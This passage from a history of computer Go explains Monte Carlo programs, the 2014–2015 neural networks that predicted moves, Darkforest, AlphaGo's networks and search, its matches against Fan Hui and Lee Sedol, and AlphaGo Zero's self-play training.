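Huang and Müller built 15 such positions, all lost for Black, and ran leading programs on them with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts. A perfect program would put Black's chances at zero. Most estimates were between 30% and 50%, and Fuego's never fell below 30%, even with 128,000 playouts. When Huang and Müller made one of White's two groups completely solid, so that only one fight remained, most programs did much better because the tree search could then resolve the fight on its own. Aya still did poorly.

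They also tested seki, a stalemate in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever tries to capture first loses their own group. Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 positions at their best settings, and Crazy Stone solved 30. GNU Go, which didn't use playouts, solved 29. Fuego, whose playouts contained no knowledge of seki, failed about half. More playouts helped only slightly, except for Aya, which went from solving 27 positions to 32.

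Zen also did by far the best on the two-group positions, solving most of them. Its developers never published their methods but had described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge. These playouts probably explain much of its advantage over Fuego and Pachi, although the positions were all on the 9×9 board and only seven programs reported the estimates needed for the two-group test.

The limit was therefore not absolute, and developers could push it back by teaching the playouts more. Pachi shows how much such knowledge mattered. Without its small three-by-three patterns it lost 447 Elo points at 20,000 playouts per move and 502 at 250,000, so the patterns were worth at least as much when the program had more time. (In MoGo's earlier tests on the small board, their value had seemed to shrink.)

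Improving the programs was slow work, however. Baudiš and Gailly had more than 80 parameters to tune and report that at most one experiment in ten made Pachi stronger. Improvements also overlapped. Two tricks for spreading the search over a cluster each added about 30 points at first, but less than 10 combined after other changes to the program. Grace notes that individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote nearly all the programs. They needed thousands of games to confirm a gain of 10 points.

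### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Nobody systematically surveyed experts about when a program would beat the best human players. Brundage looked for such a survey in 2016 and found none. The surviving forecasts are a few remarks, one or two extrapolations and a poll on a Go forum.

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, made the extrapolation with the best record. In 2011 he extended the trend in programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as only one year off, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. But progress slowed within about a year of the forecast, and the programs Yamashita had plotted were still far below professional level in 2015. The date was nearly right because a new kind of program appeared. Brundage concedes that repeating the calculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

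After MoGo beat Kim Myungwan in 2008, Hearn and others on the computer-go mailing list discussed an estimate that programs would beat professionals in 32 years. One objection was that the estimate depended heavily on how fast hardware was assumed to improve. Another was that somebody would surely find a better algorithm than MoGo's within ten years.

The forum poll records what people expected during the years of fast progress. When Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012, yoyoma (2012) asked in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* when a program would hold 7 dan. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years, two said two to three years, and two said more than five. Yoyoma was surprised to see so few doubters. It took just under four years, and nobody had chosen the three-to-five-year option.

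By 2014 expectations were more cautious. Coulom told Wired that a program would win without a handicap in "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made much the same forecast in 2007, and it proved accurate. Coulom didn't explain his estimate, but it was reasonable given recent progress. Crazy Stone had just taken 26 months to gain one rank, and four more stones at that pace would take almost nine years. At Grace's rate of one stone per year, they would take four years.

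Others expected it sooner. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Schaeffer and colleagues believed in 2014 that programs would eventually match the best humans but gave no date. At about the same time, according to Alex Champandard, researchers at a game AI gathering generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or another large company made a concerted effort.

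## 2014–2015: neural networks that predict moves

In December 2014, when the leading programs were stuck at 6 dan, two groups published neural networks that played Go without looking ahead. Each network had learned to predict which move a strong human would make, and it played the move it rated most likely. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described a network from the University of Edinburgh. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a larger one from Google and the University of Toronto.

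Earlier systems, such as Coulom's, had predicted moves from patterns, and by 2013 the best of them got about 41% of expert moves right. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the Google paper, got 34.6% with a small neural network in 2008. But none of these predictors could play a decent game on its own, and several lost consistently to GNU Go.

### How a network reads the board

A convolutional network is a neural network designed mainly for recognising images. It takes a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and it can take a Go position in the same format. Clark and Storkey used seven grids of 19 by 19 points. Three marked the player's own stones, sorted by whether their string had one, two, or at least three liberties. Three more did the same for the opponent's stones, and the last marked any point where the ko rule forbade a move.

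The network slides small filters over these grids. A filter is a set of weights, for example three by three for each grid. At every point, the network multiplies the numbers around it by the weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. One filter might add 1 for each white stone directly to the left or right and each black stone directly above or below, then subtract 3. Its output is 1 where all four stones are present and zero everywhere else, so it finds points where a black move would connect two black stones and cut two white ones apart. The network learns the weights instead of having them written by hand, and since the same filter covers the whole board, it has to learn each shape only once.

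The second layer applies new filters to the outputs of the first. With three-by-three filters, it responds to an area of five by five points, and a ninth layer responds to an area as large as the board. The last layer gives each point a score s, and the network turns the scores into probabilities by dividing eˢ for each point by the sum of eˢ over all points. If only three moves were possible, with scores of 5, 4 and 2, their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 4%.

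Training starts with random weights. The network gets a position from a human game, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the move the human played more probable. Game records suit this well because each move supplies the answer for its position, so nobody has to label the data. Maddison and colleagues got 29.4 million examples from 160,000 KGS games. Reflecting and rotating the board turns each example into up to eight.

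A deep network takes the whole board as input, so it is not limited to a small area as Fotland's automatically collected patterns were. It still does not capture the deep reading behind many professional moves, because game records contain only the moves that resulted.

### Accuracy and playing strength

Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network twice, once on 81,000 professional games and once on 86,000 games by high-ranked KGS players. Each run took four days on a single graphics processor. The resulting networks predicted 41.1% of the professional moves and 44.4% of the KGS moves. They won 85% to 91% of their games against GNU Go, and 12% to 14% against Fuego at ten seconds per move.

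Clark and Storkey estimated from these results that their networks played at about 4 or 5 kyu. This is roughly consistent with their estimate of 2 or 3 kyu for Fuego under these conditions. The networks' win rate of 12% to 14% against Fuego means a deficit of 315 to 346 Elo points, or a little over two KGS ranks at that level.

The Google network had twelve layers, 2.3 million weights and an accuracy of 55.2%. Some of its lead in accuracy probably came from its input data, which included how recently each stone had been played, because people often answer near the last move. Clark and Storkey had deliberately left this information out, fearing that a network would learn to simply play near the opponent's last move. Without it, the accuracy of Sutskever's 2008 network had dropped from 34.6% to 21.8%.

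Maddison and colleagues also trained smaller versions and matched each against GNU Go. The last column converts their win rates to Elo.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go | Elo compared with GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | +84 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | +293 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | +501 |
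| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | +616 |

Among these networks, a few percentage points of accuracy made a very large difference in playing strength. The 37.5% network was about as accurate as the older predictors and played about as badly, so the older predictors may simply not have been accurate enough to play well by choosing their top-ranked move.

Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to playing strength when comparing programs with humans, though. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur and one of the paper's authors, predicted 52% of expert moves on a small sample of positions, no better than the network, yet he was a far stronger player. His wrong guesses were presumably still good moves, while some of the network's lost a large group. Maddison and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether big groups were alive.

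Another of their tests shows the limits of imitation. The network took the rank of the player it was predicting as an input, so they could set it to play like a 1 dan or a 9 dan. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49.2% of games as a 1 dan and 67.9% as a 9 dan. The gain is 136 Elo points, whereas a difference of eight KGS ranks should be worth about 1,800.

The network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program, when Pachi had 10,000 playouts per move, and 11% when Pachi had 100,000. With 10,000 playouts, Pachi processed roughly two million positions per move, compared with one for the network.

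### Adding a search

A move predictor and a tree search compensate for each other's weaknesses. The expert's move was among the Google network's ten highest-ranked moves 94% of the time. Searching only ten moves per turn gives 10,000 lines to examine four moves ahead, compared with 3.9 billion when searching every move. If the misses are independent, those ten moves would include the expert's choice on all four turns nearly 80% of the time. The search can also reveal that a plausible-looking move loses a group.

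The network was difficult to combine with search because it was much slower. It needed 0.15 seconds for a batch of 128 positions, about 850 per second, while the search ran 47,000 playouts per second. Maddison and colleagues let the search continue while new positions waited for the network, and added the network's move predictions when they arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. They reported no games between the combination and other programs, against which the gain would probably have been smaller.

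### Darkforest

Facebook's program Darkforest put the same ideas into a full playing program. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu started work on it in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), they explain that their network predicts three moves at once: the player's next move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They hoped this would encourage it to plan ahead. Predicting three moves raised the win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points.

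The network had twelve layers with 384 filters each, and training took about two weeks on four graphics processors. It predicted 57.1% of moves, only two percentage points more than Google's network, but it did far better against other programs. None of the networks in this table used search.

| Opponent | Playouts per move | Maddison and colleagues | Darkforest, first version | Darkforest, best version |
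|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | none | 97.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% | 71.5% | 94.3% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% | 27.3% | 72.6% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% | 56.7% | 89.7% |

With Pachi and Fuego set to 100,000 playouts, the best Darkforest network was stronger than the Google network by about 530 Elo points against Pachi and 710 against Fuego, though the two papers used slightly different versions of those programs. Its larger size explains much of the difference. When Tian and Zhu trained a network with about as many weights as Google's, it won 43% to 56% of its games against Pachi at the lower playout setting, depending on whether Pachi could keep searching during its opponent's turn, compared with 47% for Google's. The rest of the difference came from the three-move prediction, professional game records and better tuning,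 which Tian and Zhu mostly changed together.

On KGS, the first version settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan, and the best, without any search, reached a stable 3 dan, Zen's rank in 2010. Tian and Zhu report that their networks judged the whole board well and made good shape, but sometimes failed to give a group two eyes or lost a capturing race. The networks also occasionally misplayed ladders, which are rare in human games because good players foresee and avoid them, so Tian and Zhu added a small separate ladder search.

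Next they combined the best network with Monte Carlo tree search. The search waited for the network's predictions at every new position and then considered only the top three moves, or the top five after move 140. With 5,000 playouts per move, the program won all 250 of its games against Pachi, which used 10,000. With 75,000 playouts and 44 graphics processors, it held a solid 5 dan rank on KGS. It also won one game and lost one against a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap.

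### January 2016

Brundage counts Darkforest's 5 dan rank as a gain of two to three dan in a few months. Much of that gain came from adding search, a one-time step. Darkforest still ranked below Zen and Crazy Stone, which already held 6 dan, but those programs had taken years to develop and Darkforest about eight months.

It came third in a KGS tournament for programs on 10 January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram. According to the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), it lost to Zen on time in a won position. Tian and Zhu write that it would otherwise have finished first, but with all other results unchanged, it would have tied on six wins with DolBaram, which had beaten it. The tournament report also lists a twelve-layer network in Aya and some use of neural network data in HiraBot, so by then the method had spread beyond Google and Facebook.

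An experimental version of Zen, called Zen19X, reached 7 dan on 28 January, the date of the *Nature* issue that carried the AlphaGo paper, but held the rank only briefly. It is unclear whether Zen19X used a neural network. Its 24 ordinary processor cores could have run a small one. But when the Japanese company Dwango announced in March that it would sponsor Zen, the project's stated reason was that the developer lacked the resources for deep learning, according to a translation pookpooi posted on a Go forum in *Deep Zen Go*.

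Zen won its next public game, but the result doesn't settle how strong it was. On 7 February, on the same type of machine, it beat the 8 dan professional Ida Atsushi after receiving a four-stone handicap. By Wedd's equivalences, a game at that handicap tests for a strength of about 5 dan. A player in yoyoma's forum thread found the game dull and thought the handicap was too large.

### Where Go would have stood without DeepMind

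These programs lacked a value network, a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Darkforest's network suggested moves, but the program still used playouts to judge who was ahead, and playouts had always handled capturing races and simultaneous fights badly. Considering so few moves added a new fault, because the program could miss the only move that saved a group. Tian and Zhu saw Darkforest play elsewhere for no reason in the middle of a tight local battle.

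Improvements in move prediction were also bringing diminishing returns. When Tian and Zhu used 17 layers instead of 12, and more filters, their network's accuracy fell to 56.4%. Adding 1,000 playouts per move gained about 300 Elo points over the first Darkforest network alone, but only about 90 over the best one. The smaller gain may just mean that a strong network needs a bigger search to improve on it, or it may mean that the playouts had become the weak part. Cazenave later used a design that is easier to train in *Residual Networks for Computer Go*, and his network reached 4 dan without search, one rank above Darkforest's.

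Neural networks would have been used to predict Go moves even without DeepMind. Huang and David Silver, who co-wrote the Google paper, worked at DeepMind, but Clark and Storkey had the same idea independently and published it in the same month. Without DeepMind, Facebook might have started from a weaker example, and perhaps later. The slowdown since 2012 would very likely still have ended, with the best programs at 6 or 7 dan in early 2016. By Wedd's equivalences, that is two or three stones weaker than the top professionals.

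It is harder to tell how quickly they would have closed that gap without AlphaGo, because everyone's later work drew on it. The Zen team estimated in March 2016 that AlphaGo was 500 Elo points ahead and hoped to gain 400 from better pattern recognition. According to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d* (2016), Zen held 8 dan on KGS by July, presumably with a move-prediction network and ordinary playouts. Its developers added a value network only in August. So move prediction could probably have brought programs within about a stone of the top, at least in fast games. But by then Zen's developers could copy AlphaGo's published design, and they had a sponsor who had come forward because of it.

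Other teams might also have found the value network. Tian and Zhu planned to train a second network, a "critic", to judge positions, but they had not yet done so, and specialists did not expect such a network to work so soon. In *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* ("Computer Go Using Deep Learning"), an article for a Japanese computing journal, Ito and Muramatsu (2016) describe the move-prediction papers as an omen of what was coming. They write that what astonished Go programmers was a network that could evaluate a position.

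## 2015–2016: AlphaGo

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. Its developer, DeepMind, had belonged to Google since 2014. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the program as a combination of existing methods at very large scale, with a lot of careful engineering.

### Learning from human games

The policy network first learned to predict human moves, much as the networks of 2014 had. Silver and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan and held back a million of them for testing. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

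The network had 13 layers and received each position as 48 grids of numbers. Some showed where the stones were, how recently each had been played and how many liberties its string had. Other grids showed how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a ladder, so the network didn't have to read ladders itself.

The version of this network that AlphaGo used in its matches had an accuracy of 55.4%. The figure usually quoted, 57.0%, belongs to a larger version that had 256 filters per layer instead of 192 and averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The larger version won 69% of its games against the match network when both played without search. But it needed 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, and when Silver and colleagues put it into AlphaGo's search, the resulting program won only 5% of its games against the normal AlphaGo.

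AlphaGo's move-prediction network was about as accurate as Google's 2014 network, which scored 55.2%, but it played much better. Without search, it won 55% of its games against Pachi, while the older network had won 11% against Pachi at a weaker setting. The extra input probably explains part of the difference. When Silver and colleagues left out 28 of the input grids, including those for captures and ladders, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points, but the network won 38% of its games against the full version.

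### Learning from self-play

A network trained to imitate people also reproduces their mistakes. DeepMind therefore made a copy of the policy network and trained it to win. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it wouldn't learn tactics that worked only against its latest version. After each game, the training program made the copy slightly more likely to play the winner's moves in the same positions and slightly less likely to play the loser's.

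This is a crude way to learn, because it also rewards the winner's bad moves. But over many games, good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, and the errors tend to cancel out. DeepMind ran 1.28 million games in one day on 50 graphics processors.

The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gain of at least 240 Elo points. Still without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move. Facebook's best Darkforest network won 73% against Pachi at the same setting.

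### The value network

The value network takes a position and returns a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). DeepMind first trained it on the human games, using the winner of each game as the correct answer for every position in it. This failed because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same answer, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

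Silver and colleagues fixed this by generating 30 million new games and taking only one position from each. To make a training example, the program

1. picked a random move number up to 450;
2. let the human-imitating policy network play both sides until just before that move;
3. made one completely random legal move;
4. let the network trained by self-play finish the game.

Each training example paired the position right after the random move with the winner of the game, which was the answer to predict. The random move added variety by leading to positions that neither network would normally reach. With this data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Training took a week on 50 graphics processors.

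The value network therefore estimates who would win if the self-play network finished the game for both sides. A program could also estimate this by having the self-play network play many games from the position, but this is much slower, since 100 playouts of 150 moves each need 15,000 network evaluations instead of one. In DeepMind's tests, the value network's estimates were nearly as accurate as the average of 100 such playouts, and consistently more accurate than the average of 100 playouts with fast, weak play.

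AlphaGo also kept fast playouts. The playout policy used about 110,000 small patterns, according to Silver and colleagues' table of inputs, and a few hand-written rules. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves but took two microseconds per move, compared with about three milliseconds for the policy network.

### How the search chose a move

AlphaGo's search followed the same four steps as earlier Monte Carlo tree search, with a different rule for selecting moves and a different way of evaluating positions. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

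Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, on the scale from −1 to +1, and P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, called its prior. As in the UCT formula, n counts the simulations that have gone through the move and N those through the position as a whole. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

Suppose a position has three moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it.

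| Move | Prior P | Simulations n | Average result Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.25 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.05 | 6 | −0.10 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The program follows move B. Move C has the smallest bonus, although the program has hardly tried it, because the policy network gives it a low probability. Under UCT, the least-tried move would have had the largest bonus. On a full-size board with 250 legal moves, using the policy network's probabilities in the bonus saves AlphaGo from testing hundreds of poor moves.

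When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there twice, once with the value network and once with a fast playout, and combines the results:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is +1 or −1 for a won or lost playout, and λ is the weight given to the playout, which was 0.5 in AlphaGo. In the example, suppose the value network gives +0.30 for the player choosing between A, B and C, but that player loses the playout. Then V = 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.35. B's average falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and its total to 0.66, so the search still selects B. After two more such results, B's total would be 0.59 and A's 0.60, and the search would switch to A.

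At the end, AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations, not the one with the highest average.

AlphaGo's search took its priors from the network trained to imitate humans, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that this worked better, presumably because people consider a range of promising moves while the self-play network concentrates on one. The self-play network's games were still used to train the value network, which performed better with them than with games by the imitating network. AlphaGo also left out RAVE, which had helped most earlier Monte Carlo programs, because it added no benefit once the search had good priors.

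The networks were much slower than playouts, so the search continued without waiting for them. It added a position to the tree only after about 40 simulations had reached it, and used quick pattern-based priors until the policy network's output was ready. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its games against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

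### The tournament against other programs

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo against five other Go programs at five seconds per move. On a single machine it won 494 of 495 games, and its results against each opponent imply that the one loss was to Zen. A win rate so close to 100% gives little information about how much stronger AlphaGo was, so they also had it give its opponents four handicap stones.

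| Program | Processors | Highest KGS rank | Elo | AlphaGo's wins when giving four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202, plus 176 graphics | none | 3,140 | not tested |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48, plus 8 graphics | none | 2,890 | not tested |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 6 dan | 1,929 | 77% |
| Zen | 8 | 6 dan | 1,888 | 86% |
| Pachi | 16 | 2 dan | 1,298 | 99% |
| Fuego | 16 | not given | 1,148 | not tested |
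| GNU Go | 1 | 5 kyu | 431 | not tested |

The version on many machines won all its games against the other programs and 77% against the single-machine version.

The four-stone handicap gave Crazy Stone three free moves, and AlphaGo's 77% win rate despite the handicap is equivalent to a lead of about one more stone, so AlphaGo was about four stones stronger. This estimate comes from games between the two programs, whereas many Elo comparisons rely on long chains of opponents. The 961-point difference in their ratings is equivalent to a little over four KGS ranks, which is almost the same result.

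### What each part contributed

DeepMind also ran AlphaGo with some parts removed, on the same single machine. Versions without the policy network took their priors from simple patterns.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2,890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2,416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2,177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2,077 |
| no | yes | no | 1,655 |
| yes, without search | no | no | 1,517 |
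| no | no | yes | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the playouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. These losses can't be added up, because how much each part contributes depends on which others are present. Starting from playouts alone, the policy network adds 959 points if it is added first and 813 if it is added after the value network. The value network adds 620 if it is added first and 474 if it is added second. Averaged over both orders, the policy network adds 886 points and the value network 547.

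The value network surprised other programmers most, but it added less to AlphaGo's strength than the policy network did. Playouts already evaluated positions to some extent, while nothing else in AlphaGo predicted moves nearly as well as the policy network. Even without playouts, which every leading program since 2006 had depended on, AlphaGo had a higher rating than any rival program and won 74% of its games against Crazy Stone.

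AlphaGo played much better with both its value network and playouts than with either alone. The full program won 95% of its games against the version without the value network and 99% against the version without playouts. Silver and colleagues explain that the value network approximates the results of strong play, while a playout follows much weaker play but scores the finished game exactly. One may therefore be accurate on a position where the other is wrong.

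The gain of 1,433 Elo points from adding both networks to the playout-only version exaggerates AlphaGo's advance over the rival programs of 2014. The playout-only version was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, because DeepMind had used fairly simple playouts and left out RAVE.

Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, is a better baseline. AlphaGo with a policy network and playouts, essentially the same design as Darkforest, was rated 2,416, and adding the value network raised it to 2,890. About half of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone came from the value network, and the rest came with a design that other teams were already using, though AlphaGo ran it on a powerful machine and with a well-trained network.

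Like other ratings based on games between related programs, these figures can misstate differences in strength. The version that used playouts won 61% of its direct games against the version that used the value network instead, rather than the 80% expected from their ratings. The playouts may therefore have been only slightly more useful than the value network.

### The match against Fan Hui

AlphaGo, running on many machines, played five formal games against Fan Hui in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan was a 2 dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. Each player had an hour per game, followed by three 30-second overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first game by 2.5 points and the other four by resignation. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full-size board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until *Nature* published its paper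 on AlphaGo in late January 2016.

The players also had five informal games with only the 30-second periods, and Fan won two of them. He had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. Fan did better in the fast games, where a person might be expected to do worse, but the difference between 5–0 and 3–2 could easily be chance. If AlphaGo's two losses fell at random among the ten games, both would be in the five informal games 22% of the time.

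AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, so it was probably stronger, but ten games are too few to tell by how much. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 44% to 97%, which corresponds to anything from slightly weaker than Fan to more than 600 Elo points stronger.

Fan's result also gives a rough check on Crazy Stone's 6 dan rank. If Crazy Stone had played at that level in the tournament, the single-machine AlphaGo, four stones stronger, would have been at amateur 10 dan, a stone above the best professionals. But that version's rating was almost the same as Fan's, and a 2 dan professional is only about an amateur 7 dan, which would put Crazy Stone at about 3 dan. Crazy Stone may have played below its usual level at five seconds per move, or AlphaGo may have been better at beating programs than people, or both.

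Top professionals who studied the games were not especially impressed. Lee Sedol thought AlphaGo had reached the top of the amateur level and that he could give it one or two stones. Ke Jie put it very close to professional level. DeepMind's rating supports their view that it was not yet a match for the best players, who had about 3,600 points on the same scale. The October version would be expected to win about 7% of games against a player with that rating.

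### The version that played Lee Sedol

DeepMind had five months to improve AlphaGo before the program played Lee, who had won 18 international titles. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the changes in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). DeepMind made both networks larger, with 256 filters per layer, and trained them for longer. To run them faster, it used 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google had designed for neural networks.

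The value network also trained on better games. The October version had trained on games that the policy network played without search, while the new version trained on fast games that the full AlphaGo program played with search. A better value network made AlphaGo stronger, so its next games were better training material, and DeepMind repeated the cycle several times.

The 2017 paper gives this version 3,739 points and the October version 3,144, a gain of 595 in five months. That estimate is based partly on games between the two versions, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength. But the professional Cho Hanseung also found AlphaGo's play greatly improved in the first game against Lee.

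Most Go players expected Lee to win. In the forum poll *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of the 113 final votes were for Lee and 23 for AlphaGo. Forum user Uberdude counted only seven people who had correctly predicted a 4–1 win for AlphaGo. The final tally shows twelve votes for that score, so some people evidently voted late. Lee himself predicted that he would win by a landslide, which was reasonable for anyone who had only seen AlphaGo's games against Fan.

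### Lee Sedol, March 2016

The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Each player had two hours per game and then three periods of one minute. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, all by resignation.

Move 37 of the second game became the most famous of the match. AlphaGo placed a stone where commentators thought no human would, and Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. DeepMind estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, a figure that Dean explains came from the network that imitated humans. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. He is not a neutral judge, but the professional commentator Michael Redmond also praised the move, calling it creative.

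The selection rule explains how AlphaGo could choose a move to which its policy network gave such a low probability. With c = 5, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, so a large enough search will try it. If the results are good, Q rises and the search can keep selecting the move without a large bonus.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee, playing White, found an unexpected move at move 78, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). AlphaGo then played badly and resigned after 180 moves. Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that the networks had not recognised move 78 as likely and had then failed to guide the search to the right answer. DeepMind fixed the problem, and by June the program was keeping its advantage after that move. AlphaGo's preference for a likely one-point win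 over a less likely win by 20, described in IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player*, might suggest a different explanation for the loss, that it had been playing too safely.

The fourth game also shows a limit of Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a single number, so it can't distinguish a program that is slightly worse everywhere from one that plays superbly except in a few kinds of position. Five games were far too few to find out how many such weaknesses AlphaGo had.

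The five games between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol were too few to estimate the program's strength precisely. A player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games 19% of the time, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win doesn't prove that it was better than he was. The score does make a much weaker AlphaGo very unlikely, since a player 230 Elo points below Lee, or about one stone, would do as well in fewer than 1% of matches. A lead of 900 points over Lee would also be consistent with the score.

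The Korean Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan rank, and DW reported that goratings.org now listed it fourth in the world, one place above Lee. DeepMind's figure of 3,739 points would have put it first, but that figure depends partly on games against other versions of AlphaGo. The games against humans alone support the more modest claim that by March 2016 AlphaGo was at least close to the level of the world's best players.

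## 2016–2026: programs after AlphaGo

In the last days of 2016, an account soon renamed Master began beating leading professionals on two Asian Go servers. By 4 January 2017 it had won 60 games and lost none, and DeepMind confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. The games were fast, which favours a program, but a player with less than a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so Master was probably at least 500 Elo points stronger than its average opponent.

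A version of Master then played Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, in Wuzhen, China, from 23 to 27 May 2017. Each player had three hours per game. AlphaGo won all three games, the first by only half a point. AlphaGo readily gave up points for safety, so the narrow margin does not show that the game was close. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the match.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, giving both a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The program used no playouts. Its input was only the stones on the board over the last eight positions and whose turn it was, without the hand-designed grids for liberties and ladders.

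The network started with random weights and learned from games the program played against itself. For every move, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network. Training then adjusted the network to match the search results.

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,100 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.20 | 100 | 0.06 |

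The network preferred A, but the search looked ahead and found B better. The target for each move is its share of the simulations. The target for the value output is the result of the finished game, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

where v is the network's estimate of the result, p its probability for each move and π the target. (A small penalty on large weights is left out here.) If the network estimated v = 0.2 and the player won, the error in the example is 0.64 for the value and 1.10 for the moves. The second part would fall to 0.78, its minimum, if the network's probabilities matched the targets exactly.

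This works because a network plays better with a search than without one. Once the network has learned to suggest B immediately, the next search can start from B and look further ahead, which again produces better training targets. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, so search still added more than 2,000 points at the end of training.

The 2015 AlphaGo was 713 Elo points weaker without playouts. AlphaGo Zero did not need them because its value estimates were much better. They came from a deeper network trained on games played with a full search instead of games between policy networks.

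After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days, it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it beat Master 89–11.

| Version | Elo, on DeepMind's scale | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| March 2016 | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
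| Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 60–0 against professionals online |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5,185 | 89–11 against Master |

A score of 89–11 corresponds to a lead of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table. The 100–0 score is harder to convert, since it fits any lead above roughly 600 points.

Master used the same kind of network and the same training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the playouts and hand-designed inputs of earlier versions. Much of the gain since the Lee Sedol match probably came from the design of the network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks raised it by about another 600.

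In 2017, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's network design in two ways, once on human games and once through self-play. The network trained on human games became better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Accuracy at predicting human moves had tracked playing strength fairly well among the networks of 2014, but it was no longer a useful guide to strength.

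### AlphaZero and the programs anyone could run

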